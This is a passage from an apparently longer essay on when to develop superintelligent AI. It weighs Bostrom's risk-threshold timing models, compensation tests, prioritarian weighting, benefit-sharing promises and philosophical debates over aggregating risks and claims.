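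Tests could improve on a pause of fixed length. In another version of the model, developers are unsure how dangerous the system is and think it equally likely that the chance of disaster is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which a system with a 30% chance of disaster would fail 30% of the time. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a fail raises it to 64%. The developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Such tests identify terrible systems fairly well but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

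The best length of delay also depends on other medical progress. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it. But if weaker AI systems made war or bioterrorism more likely, waiting would become more dangerous.

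He doesn't recommend any particular policy. A badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He worries less about a leading developer using up its own lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that any such lead is now only a few months.

### Old and young, sick and healthy

A surgeon can time an operation to suit one patient, but superintelligence would be a single operation on eight billion people, whose prospects without it are very different.

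An 80-year-old with eight years left on average loses a lot by waiting. If the risk of extinction falls by 10% a year, then under the basic timing formula she should prefer a launch as soon as the risk is down to 54%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligent medicine to give everyone. Waiting a few years barely reduces her life expectancy, so she should want the risk to be very low before anyone launches.

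Illness creates the same conflict. A cancer patient who has one year left and would gain 12 more from a cure has a threshold of 1 − 1/13, or 92%, compared with 7% for a population with an average gain of three years. The patient and her healthy neighbour could want opposite decisions even if they agreed on every fact and on how to weigh them.

People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable and secure people should. His claim is about their self-interest, which may differ from what they say they want. An old woman, for example, may prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchild.

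Prioritarians should then favour an earlier launch than people who weigh everyone's benefits equally. Global poverty does not count against this, because according to Bostrom people in poor countries have fewer years left on average. Their populations are younger, but their life expectancy is lower. The whole argument assumes that the cure reaches the old, sick and poor. He says his paper does not cover differences in how much people gain from AI, for example between countries.

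Priority also depends on who counts as worse off when lives differ in length. If it is people with few years left, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner, but if it is people who have lived fewer years so far, the young get priority. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time so far. He thinks the total length of a life is a better measure, and that the prioritarian should still launch sooner on this measure, at least in rich countries.

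The argument reverses on what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. Suppose a 20-year-old can expect to live 47 of the 50 years until she turns 70. If later years count for nothing, a perfect cure can give her at most three more years that matter, so her threshold is 1 − 47/50, or 6%. Someone aged 75 has had a full life and has little to lose from an early launch. On this view, the young have the most at stake and have not had their full share, so prioritarians should give more weight to their interests and accept a longer wait. A better quality of life after the launch would still be a benefit, but living for centuries would lose most of its value.

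Bostrom thinks the full cup view is mistaken. Old age now often brings illness, pain and loneliness, which may be why more of it seems to add little. A 75-year-old restored to health and surrounded by friends and family would have as much reason to go on living as anyone. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value being alive, but it doesn't settle whether it would be fair to risk a 20-year-old's ordinary lifespan so that people who have already had one can live much longer.

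### Objections and replies

The 97% threshold has drawn some of the sharpest criticism. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of extinction could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. One critic pointed out that, by the same formula, it would be worth killing up to 97% of people for certain so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that appalling, but a 97% chance of extinction is arguably even worse, since a surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

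Bostrom replied online that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He had added the later models because the simple one leaves out distribution and the diminishing value of extra years. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same, and that equal chances could still lead to very unequal outcomes.

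That answers anyone who reads 97% as a recommendation. But as the critic replied, launching at very high risk can still be the best choice under the later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best time to launch under the basic timing formula is after about nine years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32%.

Another objection is that Bostrom reduces what people want to the length and quality of their own lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. This is his guess, not a survey result. He adds that it would be paternalistic to override such preferences on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want. Others have objected that people want their children to be happy and the world not to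 end, and that a count of healthy years captures neither.

Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes. He pointed out that his paper does consider concern for relatives, which he expects to roughly cancel out because grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young would hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. However, this works only for people who are already alive. No opposing wish cancels the wish for humanity to continue, and Bostrom accepted that it would need a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction. Häggström also complained that the paper never mentions consent, which concerns who may decide on the operation. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice, whoever makes it.

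The models also treat immediate death as the worst possible outcome. Some readers feared that AI could instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. If the bad outcome lasted 1,400 years and was as bad each year as the good outcome is good, the threshold in the simple model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

The most serious objection is that the paper leaves out future people, and even a modest concern for them changes the results considerably. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. If people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect later generations, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would lower the risk at launch from 32% to about 16%.

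Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis while leaving the other half for later. The paper says repeatedly that it considers only existing people, but its abstract and conclusion compare developing superintelligence to surgery without adding that the comparison holds only if nobody except people now alive matters.

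## When the average rises and most people lose: compensation and priority for the worse off

Jones's planner and Bostrom's heart patient both represent an average person who receives the average gain. Nobody in the earlier example of 100 people receives that gain. If the technology works, 20 of them rise from 10 to 70 and the other 80 fall to 5, so the typical person is worse off even though the mean rises.

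The change is also not a Pareto improvement, which would make someone better off and no one worse off. A single loser among 99 winners is enough to fail that standard. An economist who approved only of Pareto improvements would hardly ever approve of an economic policy because, as Hicks (1939) pointed out in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, any ordinary policy change alters prices, which helps the people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other.

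### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Hicks and the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a weaker standard in 1939. Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept out cheap foreign grain. Repeal made bread cheaper but hurt landlords. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod had argued that the nation's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone affected counted as equal in some sense. Kaldor thought economists could avoid that judgement. In a passage quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, he wrote that they need only show that the rest of the community could fully compensate the landlords and still be better off. He considered whether to actually pay the landlords a political question.

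This compensation test is attractive because it never compares one person's welfare with another's. It depends only on whether each person would be at least as well off as before. Hicks likened measuring a society's welfare to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. Someone has to choose weights to combine the readings. Equal weights, he noted, are just one possible choice, so the mean is less neutral than it looks.

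The change in the 100-person example easily passes the compensation test. If each of the 20 winners gives up 20 units, the total of 400 restores all 80 losers to 10, and the winners keep 50 each. The change would pass even if collecting and paying out the money were very wasteful. Each winner could give up as much as 60 without ending below 10, and only a third of that would have to reach the losers. Hicks insisted on counting such waste, and he expected that economists who did so would reject many reforms with small gains.

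The risk of extinction increases the compensation that losers need. A loser who gets exactly her current 10 if the technology works, and dies if it fails, is worse off in expectation than she is now. With a 2% risk of extinction, she needs 10/0.98, or about 10.2, in the good outcome to break even. All the compensation has to come in that outcome, because after an extinction nobody is left to give or receive it.

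| Risk that everyone dies | Welfare each loser needs if the technology works | Each winner pays | Each winner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 2% | 10.2 | 20.8 | 49.2 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 24.4 | 45.6 |
| 30% | 14.3 | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| 44% | 18 | 52 | 18 |

The winners can compensate everyone until the risk reaches about 44%, where an equal split leaves nobody better off in expectation than today. That is also the highest risk acceptable to someone who looks only at the mean. The two rules always agree in this example because the amount available for compensation depends only on the total. If a loser thought death as bad as losing 100 units, instead of the 10 assumed here, the amount she would need to accept a 2% risk would rise from 10.2 to about 12.

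### When nobody pays

In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that the compensation test is either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do pay the losers, nobody loses, and the change is a Pareto improvement that needs no special test. If they don't pay, it is hard to see why it should matter to the losers that they could have, since the 80 people at 5 are just as poor whether or not the 20 could have afforded to help them.

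Hicks wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" large enough to give all sound policy a bad name. He wanted economists to consider every reform together with some scheme of compensation. But he denied that compensation was always due, because some losses are risks that people should have allowed for, and he thought this was probably reason enough not to compensate losses from ordinary inventions. This reason seems weaker for transformative AI. A translator who trained 20 years ago could have foreseen better dictionaries, but hardly a machine that would do the whole job.

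A better defence of the test rests on many decisions taken together. Someone who loses from one reform will probably gain from another, so a society that always follows the test may make nearly everyone better off in the long run, even without compensation. Suppose the technology arrives as ten separate reforms, each a tenth of the size. Each reform gives 6 units to each of 20 people picked at random and takes half a unit from each of the other 80. The total gain is the same as before, but anyone who wins at least once comes out ahead, and about 89% of people will, compared with 20% under one big reform.

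This defence fails if the same 20 people win every time, as they might if they own the companies. It also requires many reforms, each too small to ruin the losers before their turn comes. Transformative AI might be one very large change that leaves its losers with less to offer in the next round, and there would be no next round if it killed everyone.

The test can also give contradictory results, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Adam gets 2 units of welfare from each unit of medicine and 1 from each unit of housing, while Eve gets 1 from medicine and 2 from housing. A technology raises the supply of medicine from 10 units to 20 but cuts the supply of housing from 20 to 10.

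| | Adam has | Eve has | Adam's welfare | Eve's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 medicine, 12 housing | 8 housing | 32 | 16 |
| After | 8 medicine | 12 medicine, 10 housing | 16 | 32 |

Eve gains from the change and could compensate Adam. If she gave him 8 of her units of medicine, he would be back at 32 and she would still have 24, more than the 16 she began with, so the change passes the test. But undoing the change also passes. Adam would gain from that, and if he gave Eve 8 units of housing, she would stay at 32 and he would still have 24. The test therefore ranks each situation above the other.

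Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the compensation test and reversing it fails. Paul Samuelson wanted a stricter condition, that the new situation offer more than the old one however the goods are divided. The example of the 100 people avoids the problem because it measures everything in a single transferable unit. The New Palgrave entry explains that adding up gains in money is safe when relative prices stay the same, and that applied economists have to hope those prices don't change too much. That hope is reasonable for a new bridge, but a technology as important as the Industrial Revolution would change nearly every price.

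We also cannot assume that a $100 gain to one person exactly offsets a $100 cost to another, as an essay published by Econlib points out. Ian Little, another critic of the test, wanted a separate judgement on whether the new distribution was acceptable. He also stressed that a policy change should be compared with the other policies a government could adopt. For the 100 people, the alternatives include the same technology with a tax on the winners. If that option is available, improving on the status quo is not enough to justify leaving 80 people at 5.

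### Giving more weight to the worse off

Little's separate judgement requires comparing the welfare of different people, which Kaldor and Hicks had hoped to avoid. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that questions about equality can't be answered without such comparisons, and defends making them. A social welfare function is a formula that makes the comparison explicit. It combines everyone's welfare into one number, and a higher number means a better outcome.

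The simplest such function adds up everyone's welfare. Prioritarians transform each person's welfare before adding it up, so that every extra unit counts for less than the one before. One such transformation is the square root. With all 100 people at 10, the total is 100 × √10, or about 316. If the technology works, 20 people are at 70 and 80 are at 5, so the total is 20 × √70 + 80 × √5, or about 346. A square-root prioritarian therefore approves of the change, even though four people in five lose.

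Taking the logarithm of welfare gives more priority to the worse off than taking the square root. We can compare the results using the equivalent equal welfare, the level that would be exactly as good as the resulting distribution if everyone had it. This level is about 12 with the square root and about 8.5 with the logarithm. Since the present level is 10, a prioritarian who uses the square root would accept the change, while one who uses the logarithm would reject it.

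Both functions belong to a family with a single parameter, which is 0 for the plain sum, 0.5 for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. The verdict changes at about 0.74. At that value, an extra unit for someone at 5 counts about seven times as much as one for someone at 70, compared with 3.7 times under the square root and 14 times under the logarithm. People who agree that the worse off deserve priority can therefore disagree about the technology even if they accept the same facts.

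No calculation picks the right parameter, but people can test their own view of it by imagining a tax that takes a small amount from someone at 70 to benefit someone at 5, with some of it lost on the way. Under the square root, the tax is worthwhile if no more than 73% is lost, but under the logarithm that limit rises to 93%. Anyone who finds 93% absurd has a reason to choose a lower parameter, and so to judge the technology more favourably.

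The logarithm can't be used to weigh a chance of extinction. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so if death counts as 0, even the smallest chance of one death outweighs any benefit, and crossing the road could never be justified. The square root gives usable answers, which depend on how people share the gains.

| If the technology works | Threshold for the mean | Threshold for the square root |
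|---|---|---|
| 20 people have 70, 80 have 5 | 44% | 9% |
| The winners restore the losers: 20 have 50, 80 have 10 | 44% | 20% |
| Everyone has 18 | 44% | 25% |

Sharing the gains nearly triples the risk that a square-root prioritarian would accept, though it doesn't make the technology safer. Even with equal shares, the threshold stays below 44%, because a function that discounts high levels of welfare also lowers the value of gambles between a high level and death.

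These thresholds apply to people's outcomes ex post. If nobody knows who the winners will be, a prioritarian who judges ex ante sees 100 people with equal prospects, so priority makes no difference and the technology is acceptable even under the logarithm. Priority for the worse off can also be a reason to launch early, as in Bostrom's argument that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch.

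### Weights in government

Governments have used a version of the same idea when they add up the costs and benefits of a policy. Their usual reason is that an extra pound improves a poor person's welfare more than a rich person's. Prioritarians accept that and also give extra weight to the poor person's welfare.

The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising policies, describes weights with a parameter of 1.3. With these weights, a pound for someone on half the median income counts about two and a half times as much as a pound for someone on the median. In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget allowed federal agencies to use similar weights with a parameter of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke that guidance and restore the 2003 version, under which agencies describe the effects on different groups separately.

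Weights based on people's present incomes suit small projects better than large ones. Everyone in the example starts at 10, so if those numbers were incomes, everyone would get the same weight and the change would pass. The inequality appears only after the change. An official who applied the British parameter to the final incomes would find the new distribution as good as everyone having about 7.4, and would reject it.

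### How progress can lower most incomes

A technology that lets people produce more could still make most of them poorer, mainly because workers would have to compete with machines. If AI can do a job for $5 an hour, employers will not go on paying people $30 for it. Some of the saving goes to customers through lower prices, and the rest goes to whoever owns the AI. Displaced workers may find other work that still needs people, but if AI can do nearly everything, wages could fall across the economy even as output rises. Cheaper goods would make up for part of the loss, but AI can't make more of some things, such as land, whose price the newly rich might drive up.

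Who owns the machines then matters a great deal. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) note in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that wages have always been more equal than incomes from capital. If superintelligent AI replaced most labour, a larger share of income would go to capital, and inequality would rise unless something else offset it. There may also be only a few owners. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that AI systems cost a great deal to develop but very little to copy, which favours large producers.

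Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, gives an example in which total output rises by 50% but the typical household's share of it halves. That household's consumption falls by 25%, to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its previous level. Both inputs are assumptions that nobody has estimated from data. AI generated nearly all of the paper, and Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, states in a preface that its Proposition 3 is incorrect as written, but this calculation doesn't depend on that proposition.

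If output rises by 50%, a household is better off as long as it keeps more than two-thirds of its old share of output. If output rises tenfold, it needs to keep only more than a tenth. Very fast growth therefore makes it less likely that most people end up poorer than they are now, though they could still fall far behind the owners.

Chen's numbers also pass the compensation test. Suppose households begin with 70 of every 100 units and the owners of AI with 30. Afterwards households have 52.5 and the owners have 97.5, so the owners gain 67.5, nearly four times the 17.5 that households lose.

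### Promises to share

If the owners could pay so easily, the remaining problem is making sure they do. Bostrom and colleagues argue for sharing the benefits because people everywhere bear the risk. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She will bear her share of the danger from superintelligence whether or not she consents, so fairness requires that she also get a share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider paying people for exposure to a risk, especially when nobody could compensate them after the harm, for instance because they would be dead. They add that charging innovators for the risks they impose, without rewarding them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful experiments.

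On this principle, the 80 losers are owed something for the danger as well as for their lost income, and the 20 winners are owed something for the danger if they did not choose it. At the rate Jones uses for the United States, about $10,000 for a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, compensation for a 2% risk would be $200,000 per person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to about $68 trillion, more than two years of the country's economic output. People would probably ask for even more, since they tend to want more money for each additional bit of risk. A small share of the benefits may be a fair gesture but still fall well short of compensation.

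Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, 5% of its output would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year. In 2017, the same share would have given each person about $530. They argue that in so rich a world, whether the owners gave anything at all would matter more than whether they gave 1% or 10%.

They also explain why agreeing on this early would be better. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence, or where, most people would gain from a kind of insurance in which the eventual winners support everyone else. People value a first fortune more than a second, so the security is worth much more to them than the part of a possible windfall they would give up. Once the winners know who they are, they no longer have a selfish reason to sign.

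A company could commit in advance to giving away a share of any profits above some extraordinary level. This commitment is often called a windfall clause. It costs the company little today, because such profits will probably never come, and it takes effect only when the company can easily afford it. But by then the company may also be powerful enough to ignore it.

Ordinary contracts work because a court can force a company to pay. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways AI could weaken that kind of pressure. The first organisation to build superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. Automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without public support, and so keep more of the national income. Existing agreements might also start to break down under very rapid change. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also want power to remain widely spread, so that people keep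 control over their own lives.

Losers have to be promised more if they doubt that the winners will compensate them. A loser who faces a 2% risk of death and is certain of compensation needs 10.2 in the good outcome to be no worse off in expectation than she is today. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the winners will keep their word, they have to promise her 15.4. If she puts that chance below 40%, even the promise of an equal split, at 18 each, leaves her worse off in expectation.

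Giving people shares in AI companies before anyone knows how valuable the shares will become would reduce the problem, because the losers would already own part of the gains and would not have to ask for them. Shares also pay out in the right outcome, since they are worth most if the technology succeeds. But a share is also a legal claim, so its owners would still depend on institutions that can make the company honour it.

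## Whether many people's gains can outweigh one person's loss

Prioritarians give a loser's welfare extra weight, but they still add everything up, so enough small gains can outweigh any loss. Some philosophers object to adding up different people's gains and losses at all. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians, who want the largest possible total of welfare, reason about a whole society in a way that suits only a single life, where the same person bears the losses and gets the gains. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

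### Justifying a loss to the person who bears it

In his 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek considers a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin, so that all six had an even chance. According to *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024), his reason was that no single person would suffer the five people's combined harm.

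Few philosophers accept the coin toss. T. M. Scanlon shares Taurek's concern for individuals but lets numbers break a tie between equally strong complaints. Under his contractualism, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and only individuals' objections count, considered one at a time. His best-known example is a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match. Scanlon thinks the station must free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as the technician's.

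Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a similar case in which a bystander can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man, but only by making all the passengers late. Almost everyone thinks she must stop it, even if the train carries an unimaginable number of passengers. Some philosophers add that even weighing the delays against the man's life would disrespect him.

Alastair Norcross disagreed in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Most people would save a large number from a terrible injury before saving one person from death, and would save a much larger number from a slightly lesser injury before saving the first group. Continuing in small steps eventually leads to headaches, so if "better than" carries over from each step to the next, preventing enough headaches is better than preventing one death. Norcross accepted this, and argued that ordinary policy already assumes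 something like it. Lower speed limits would save lives and only slightly inconvenience each driver, yet hardly anyone thinks governments must keep lowering them. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the technician is already suffering, while a higher speed limit exposes each road user to a small risk. The main dispute about applying such views to AI is whether that difference matters.

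### Adding up only similar claims

Alex Voorhoeve proposed a middle view in 2014. On this view, each person has a claim against being harmed, and its strength depends on the size of the harm. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We add up only the relevant claims on each side and satisfy the claims on the side with the larger total.

Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from paralysis 60 and a claim to be saved from a headache 0.01. Suppose also that a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Saving ten people from paralysis then outweighs saving one from death, by 600 to 100, but preventing any number of headaches does not. The numbers are invented, and nobody has a precise figure for the cut-off.

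Voorhoeve's explanation of the cut-off starts from how much people may favour themselves. A person has to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, but she doesn't have to give up her own life, or probably her legs. Curran turns this into a test, on which a claim to be spared a harm is relevant only if a person would be morally allowed to protect herself from that harm instead of saving someone else from the greater one.

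By this test, the claims of people a cure would save can compete with the claims of people a catastrophe would kill, because both are claims to stay alive. Claims to convenience can't compete with either. Luxury is a little harder to place, because in Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, unlimited wealth raises an average American's yearly utility only from 6 to 7. Her claim to unlimited wealth would then be a sixth as strong as her claim to stay alive for the same years, and her claim to a second car would be far weaker.

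Lost livelihoods probably count against a cure. Most people think someone is allowed to refuse to halve her income permanently to save one stranger. If they are right, her claim to keep her income can be weighed against a patient's claim to be cured, and enough ruined livelihoods could outweigh a life.

However, these limits apply only when the people who gain are different from the people who lose. Jones's representative person trades her own safety for her own benefit, and a person may risk her life for money or a holiday. The objection arises when some people get the luxuries while others bear only the risk.

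### Complaints about prospects and complaints about outcomes

People can have ex ante complaints about the risks a choice exposes them to, and ex post complaints about how it turns out for them. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease unless each gets a dose. Ex ante, Bernard has by far the strongest complaint, because without the medicine he faces almost certain death while each of the others faces a one-in-five risk. Ex post, one person dies whoever gets the medicine, and that person's complaint is equally strong in either case.

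Johann Frick defends judging by prospects in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Francis describes a version of his vaccine case in which doctors can protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease. The vaccine gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, so about 100 will die. If the disease is bad enough, vaccination improves every child's prospects, so nobody has a complaint ex ante. If we judge by outcomes instead, the children who die have stronger complaints than any child who would merely fall ill without the vaccine. That seems to forbid a vaccine that every sensible parent would choose.

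Frick contrasts this kind of case with one in which the victims are known in advance. If doctors knew which 100 children would die, and had to vaccinate everyone or no one, those children would face certain death for the sake of others' health. If we judge the choice by each person's prospects, vaccinating everyone would then be wrong, even though the number of deaths is the same.

Francis raises the opposite problem with a case in which a lottery will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers, chosen at random. A rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, so someone who compares individual prospects should save Ted. Frick agrees that saving Ted would be a mistake and concludes that complaints are only part of morality, since we also have reason simply to make people better off. Francis replies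 that these further reasons must themselves be limited, or headaches will again outweigh deaths. But once they have the right limits, they seem enough to explain which choice is right, and it becomes unclear what the complaints add.

Another objection to relying on prospects is that they depend on ignorance. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two boys, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. One medicine would leave both with a considerable impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where perfect sight is 1. A second would give one boy perfect sight and leave the other at 0.65, with each boy equally likely to get either result. The second medicine gives both boys better prospects, with an expected value of 0.825 each.

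Teresa, the stranger who can supply only one of the medicines, cares enough about the worse off that she would choose the first medicine if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, and also if she knew it would be Adam. She therefore already knows what she would decide with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it would be irrational to decide otherwise now. They allow that an equal chance may make an unequal result less unfair, which could justify a different choice if this kind of fairness matters enough.

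Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument, more cautiously, to cancer screening. In 2009 an American task force recommended against routine breast screening for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Yet screening would have saved some women from an early death, which would have put them among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think officials should not decide against screening just because every woman's prospects are slightly better without it.

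### The hundred people once more

If the 100 people know who will win and who will lose, a loser's expected welfare falls from 10 to 4.9 with the technology, so her complaint against it is 5.1. A winner's rises from 10 to 68.6, so his complaint against a ban is 58.6. Anyone who compares complaints one at a time, by size alone, should therefore allow the technology. The acceptable-risk threshold under this rule is about 73%, well above the 44% threshold for mean welfare, because the rule doesn't take into account that losers outnumber winners four to one.

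Voorhoeve's view doesn't change the verdict either. If the losers' claims are strong enough to be relevant, they total 408 against the winners' 1,172, and if they are too weak, they aren't counted. A limit on aggregation often protects the few from the many, and here it protects the few who stand to gain most.

On Scanlon's view, the strength of a complaint depends on more than how much the person stands to gain or lose. A complaint may also be stronger because the person is badly off or would lose something she already has. But for the loser's complaint to match the winner's, each unit of her loss would have to count at least 11.5 times as much as a unit of the winner's gain. Even with the logarithmic weights described earlier and no risk of extinction, the winner's complaint would be nearly three times as strong as the loser's.

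If nobody knows who will lose and everyone has the same chance of losing, everyone's prospects improve, so nobody has a complaint before the outcome is known. But whether everyone's prospects improve depends on how we identify people. A named person has a prospect of 17.64, while "whoever ends up among the losers" has a prospect of 4.9. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the rule of approving whatever improves everyone's prospects is not completely defined.

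The argument about Adam and Bill could overturn the verdict. A logarithmic prioritarian thinks extinction would be worse than the present, and so would success, whoever the winners turn out to be. Whatever happens, she will wish that nobody had built the technology, so she should reject it now even though it improves everyone's prospects.

A square-root prioritarian prefers success to the present and the present to extinction. She can't tell what she would choose with full information, so the argument gives her no guidance. It also gives none to anyone choosing a version in which all 100 share the gains equally. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument implies nothing when everyone's fortunes rise and fall together. It can therefore count against an unequal technology, but not against the risk of extinction by itself.

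If we judge the technology after a catastrophe, all 100 people have a complaint, and nobody has gained anything that could outweigh it. But if that were enough to forbid the technology, it would also be enough to forbid flying, since a plane might fall on someone who never flies. Most philosophers who judge by outcomes therefore discount each complaint by the probability of the harm. If that probability is 2%, the loss of a life worth 10 becomes a complaint of 0.2.

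Discounting makes the view workable but also brings it closer to the calculation of expected welfare that contractualists wanted to avoid. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualists face a general dilemma, because many of the proposed alternatives to aggregation are aggregation under another name, and the others would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

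### Small risks that add up

Taking small risks repeatedly can lead to a trade that people would refuse to make all at once. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) argues that two plausible claims are inconsistent: that it is wrong to cure many people's headaches instead of saving a life, and that it is acceptable to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure her headache. Suppose a pill has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing the person who takes it. Giving it to one patient seems fine, but giving it to a billion patients, one at a time, would cure a billion headaches and cause about 100 deaths.

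On the middle view, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, but no number of migraines can. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) uses risk to argue that no version of this view can be adequate. According to Francis, Horton finds it bizarre to hold that no number of trivial harms can outweigh the death of a known person, but that enough of them can outweigh the death of someone yet to be picked by chance.

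Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, answers that Horton's problem doesn't come from risk, because exactly parallel arguments work in cases without risk. These arguments rely on principles about how choices made at different times must fit together, which Wu rejects. This saves the middle view from contradiction but leaves open whether to judge each step or the whole series. For example, if a company releases a thousand AI systems, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 1%. A small convenience might seem to justify each release, but nobody would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for a thousand small conveniences.

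### Whether a tiny reduction in risk counts

Curran applies limits on aggregation to AI risk. In one example, Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research into AI security. The research would protect a country of 100 million people by lowering each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. In expectation, it would save 50 lives, 40 more than the treatment.

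If we judge claims by people's prospects, each of the ten patients has a claim against nearly certain death, while each of the 100 million has a claim against an extra risk of one in two million. Curran argues that such a small risk is not relevant. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road and would run a tiny risk of being hit by an unseen car if he crossed to help. He would be wrong to stay put just to avoid that risk, so he can't weigh it against the child's life.

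Curran concludes that Arthur must still treat the ten patients when his research is judged by outcomes. If the 100 million people faced independent risks, about 50 of them would die without the research, and those 50 would have strong complaints. But an AI catastrophe would kill either all of them or none. Arthur can't tell the ten patients that he let them die to save 50 others, because almost certainly nobody else would have died. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million complaints almost to nothing.

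The argument applies to one small contribution at a time, but the year's delay considered earlier cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, which is 20,000 times the reduction Arthur can buy. If Harry had a 1% chance of being killed on the road, many people would think he could refuse to cross. If they are right, then by Curran's test a claim against a 1% risk of death is relevant to a cancer patient's claim. We can add up such claims, and the total again favours waiting.

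Small reductions in risk can also add up. If 20,000 donors in Arthur's position each lowered the risk by one in two million, together they would lower it by one percentage point and save a million lives in expectation. If each followed Curran's reasoning separately, they would save 200,000 patients instead. A government choosing for all of them at once could reach the opposite decision.

Francis thinks that even tiny risks of death are relevant. In his main example, a rescuer can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die, which saves 800 lives in expectation. He starts from the lottery that was certain to kill 800 New Yorkers. Saving them clearly mattered more than saving Ted, so the New Yorkers' claims must have been relevant to Ted's. Each New Yorker has the same risk in the new case, and if we take people one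 at a time, the strength of one person's claim can't depend on whether the others would die with her. He concludes that the claims are still relevant and that the rescuer should protect the New Yorkers.

Curran considers a similar proposal, to decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for risk. She objects that it would forbid a new flight path that saves many travellers time but creates a tiny risk of death for an island's only inhabitant, because his claim to avoid death would make all the travellers' claims to convenience irrelevant.

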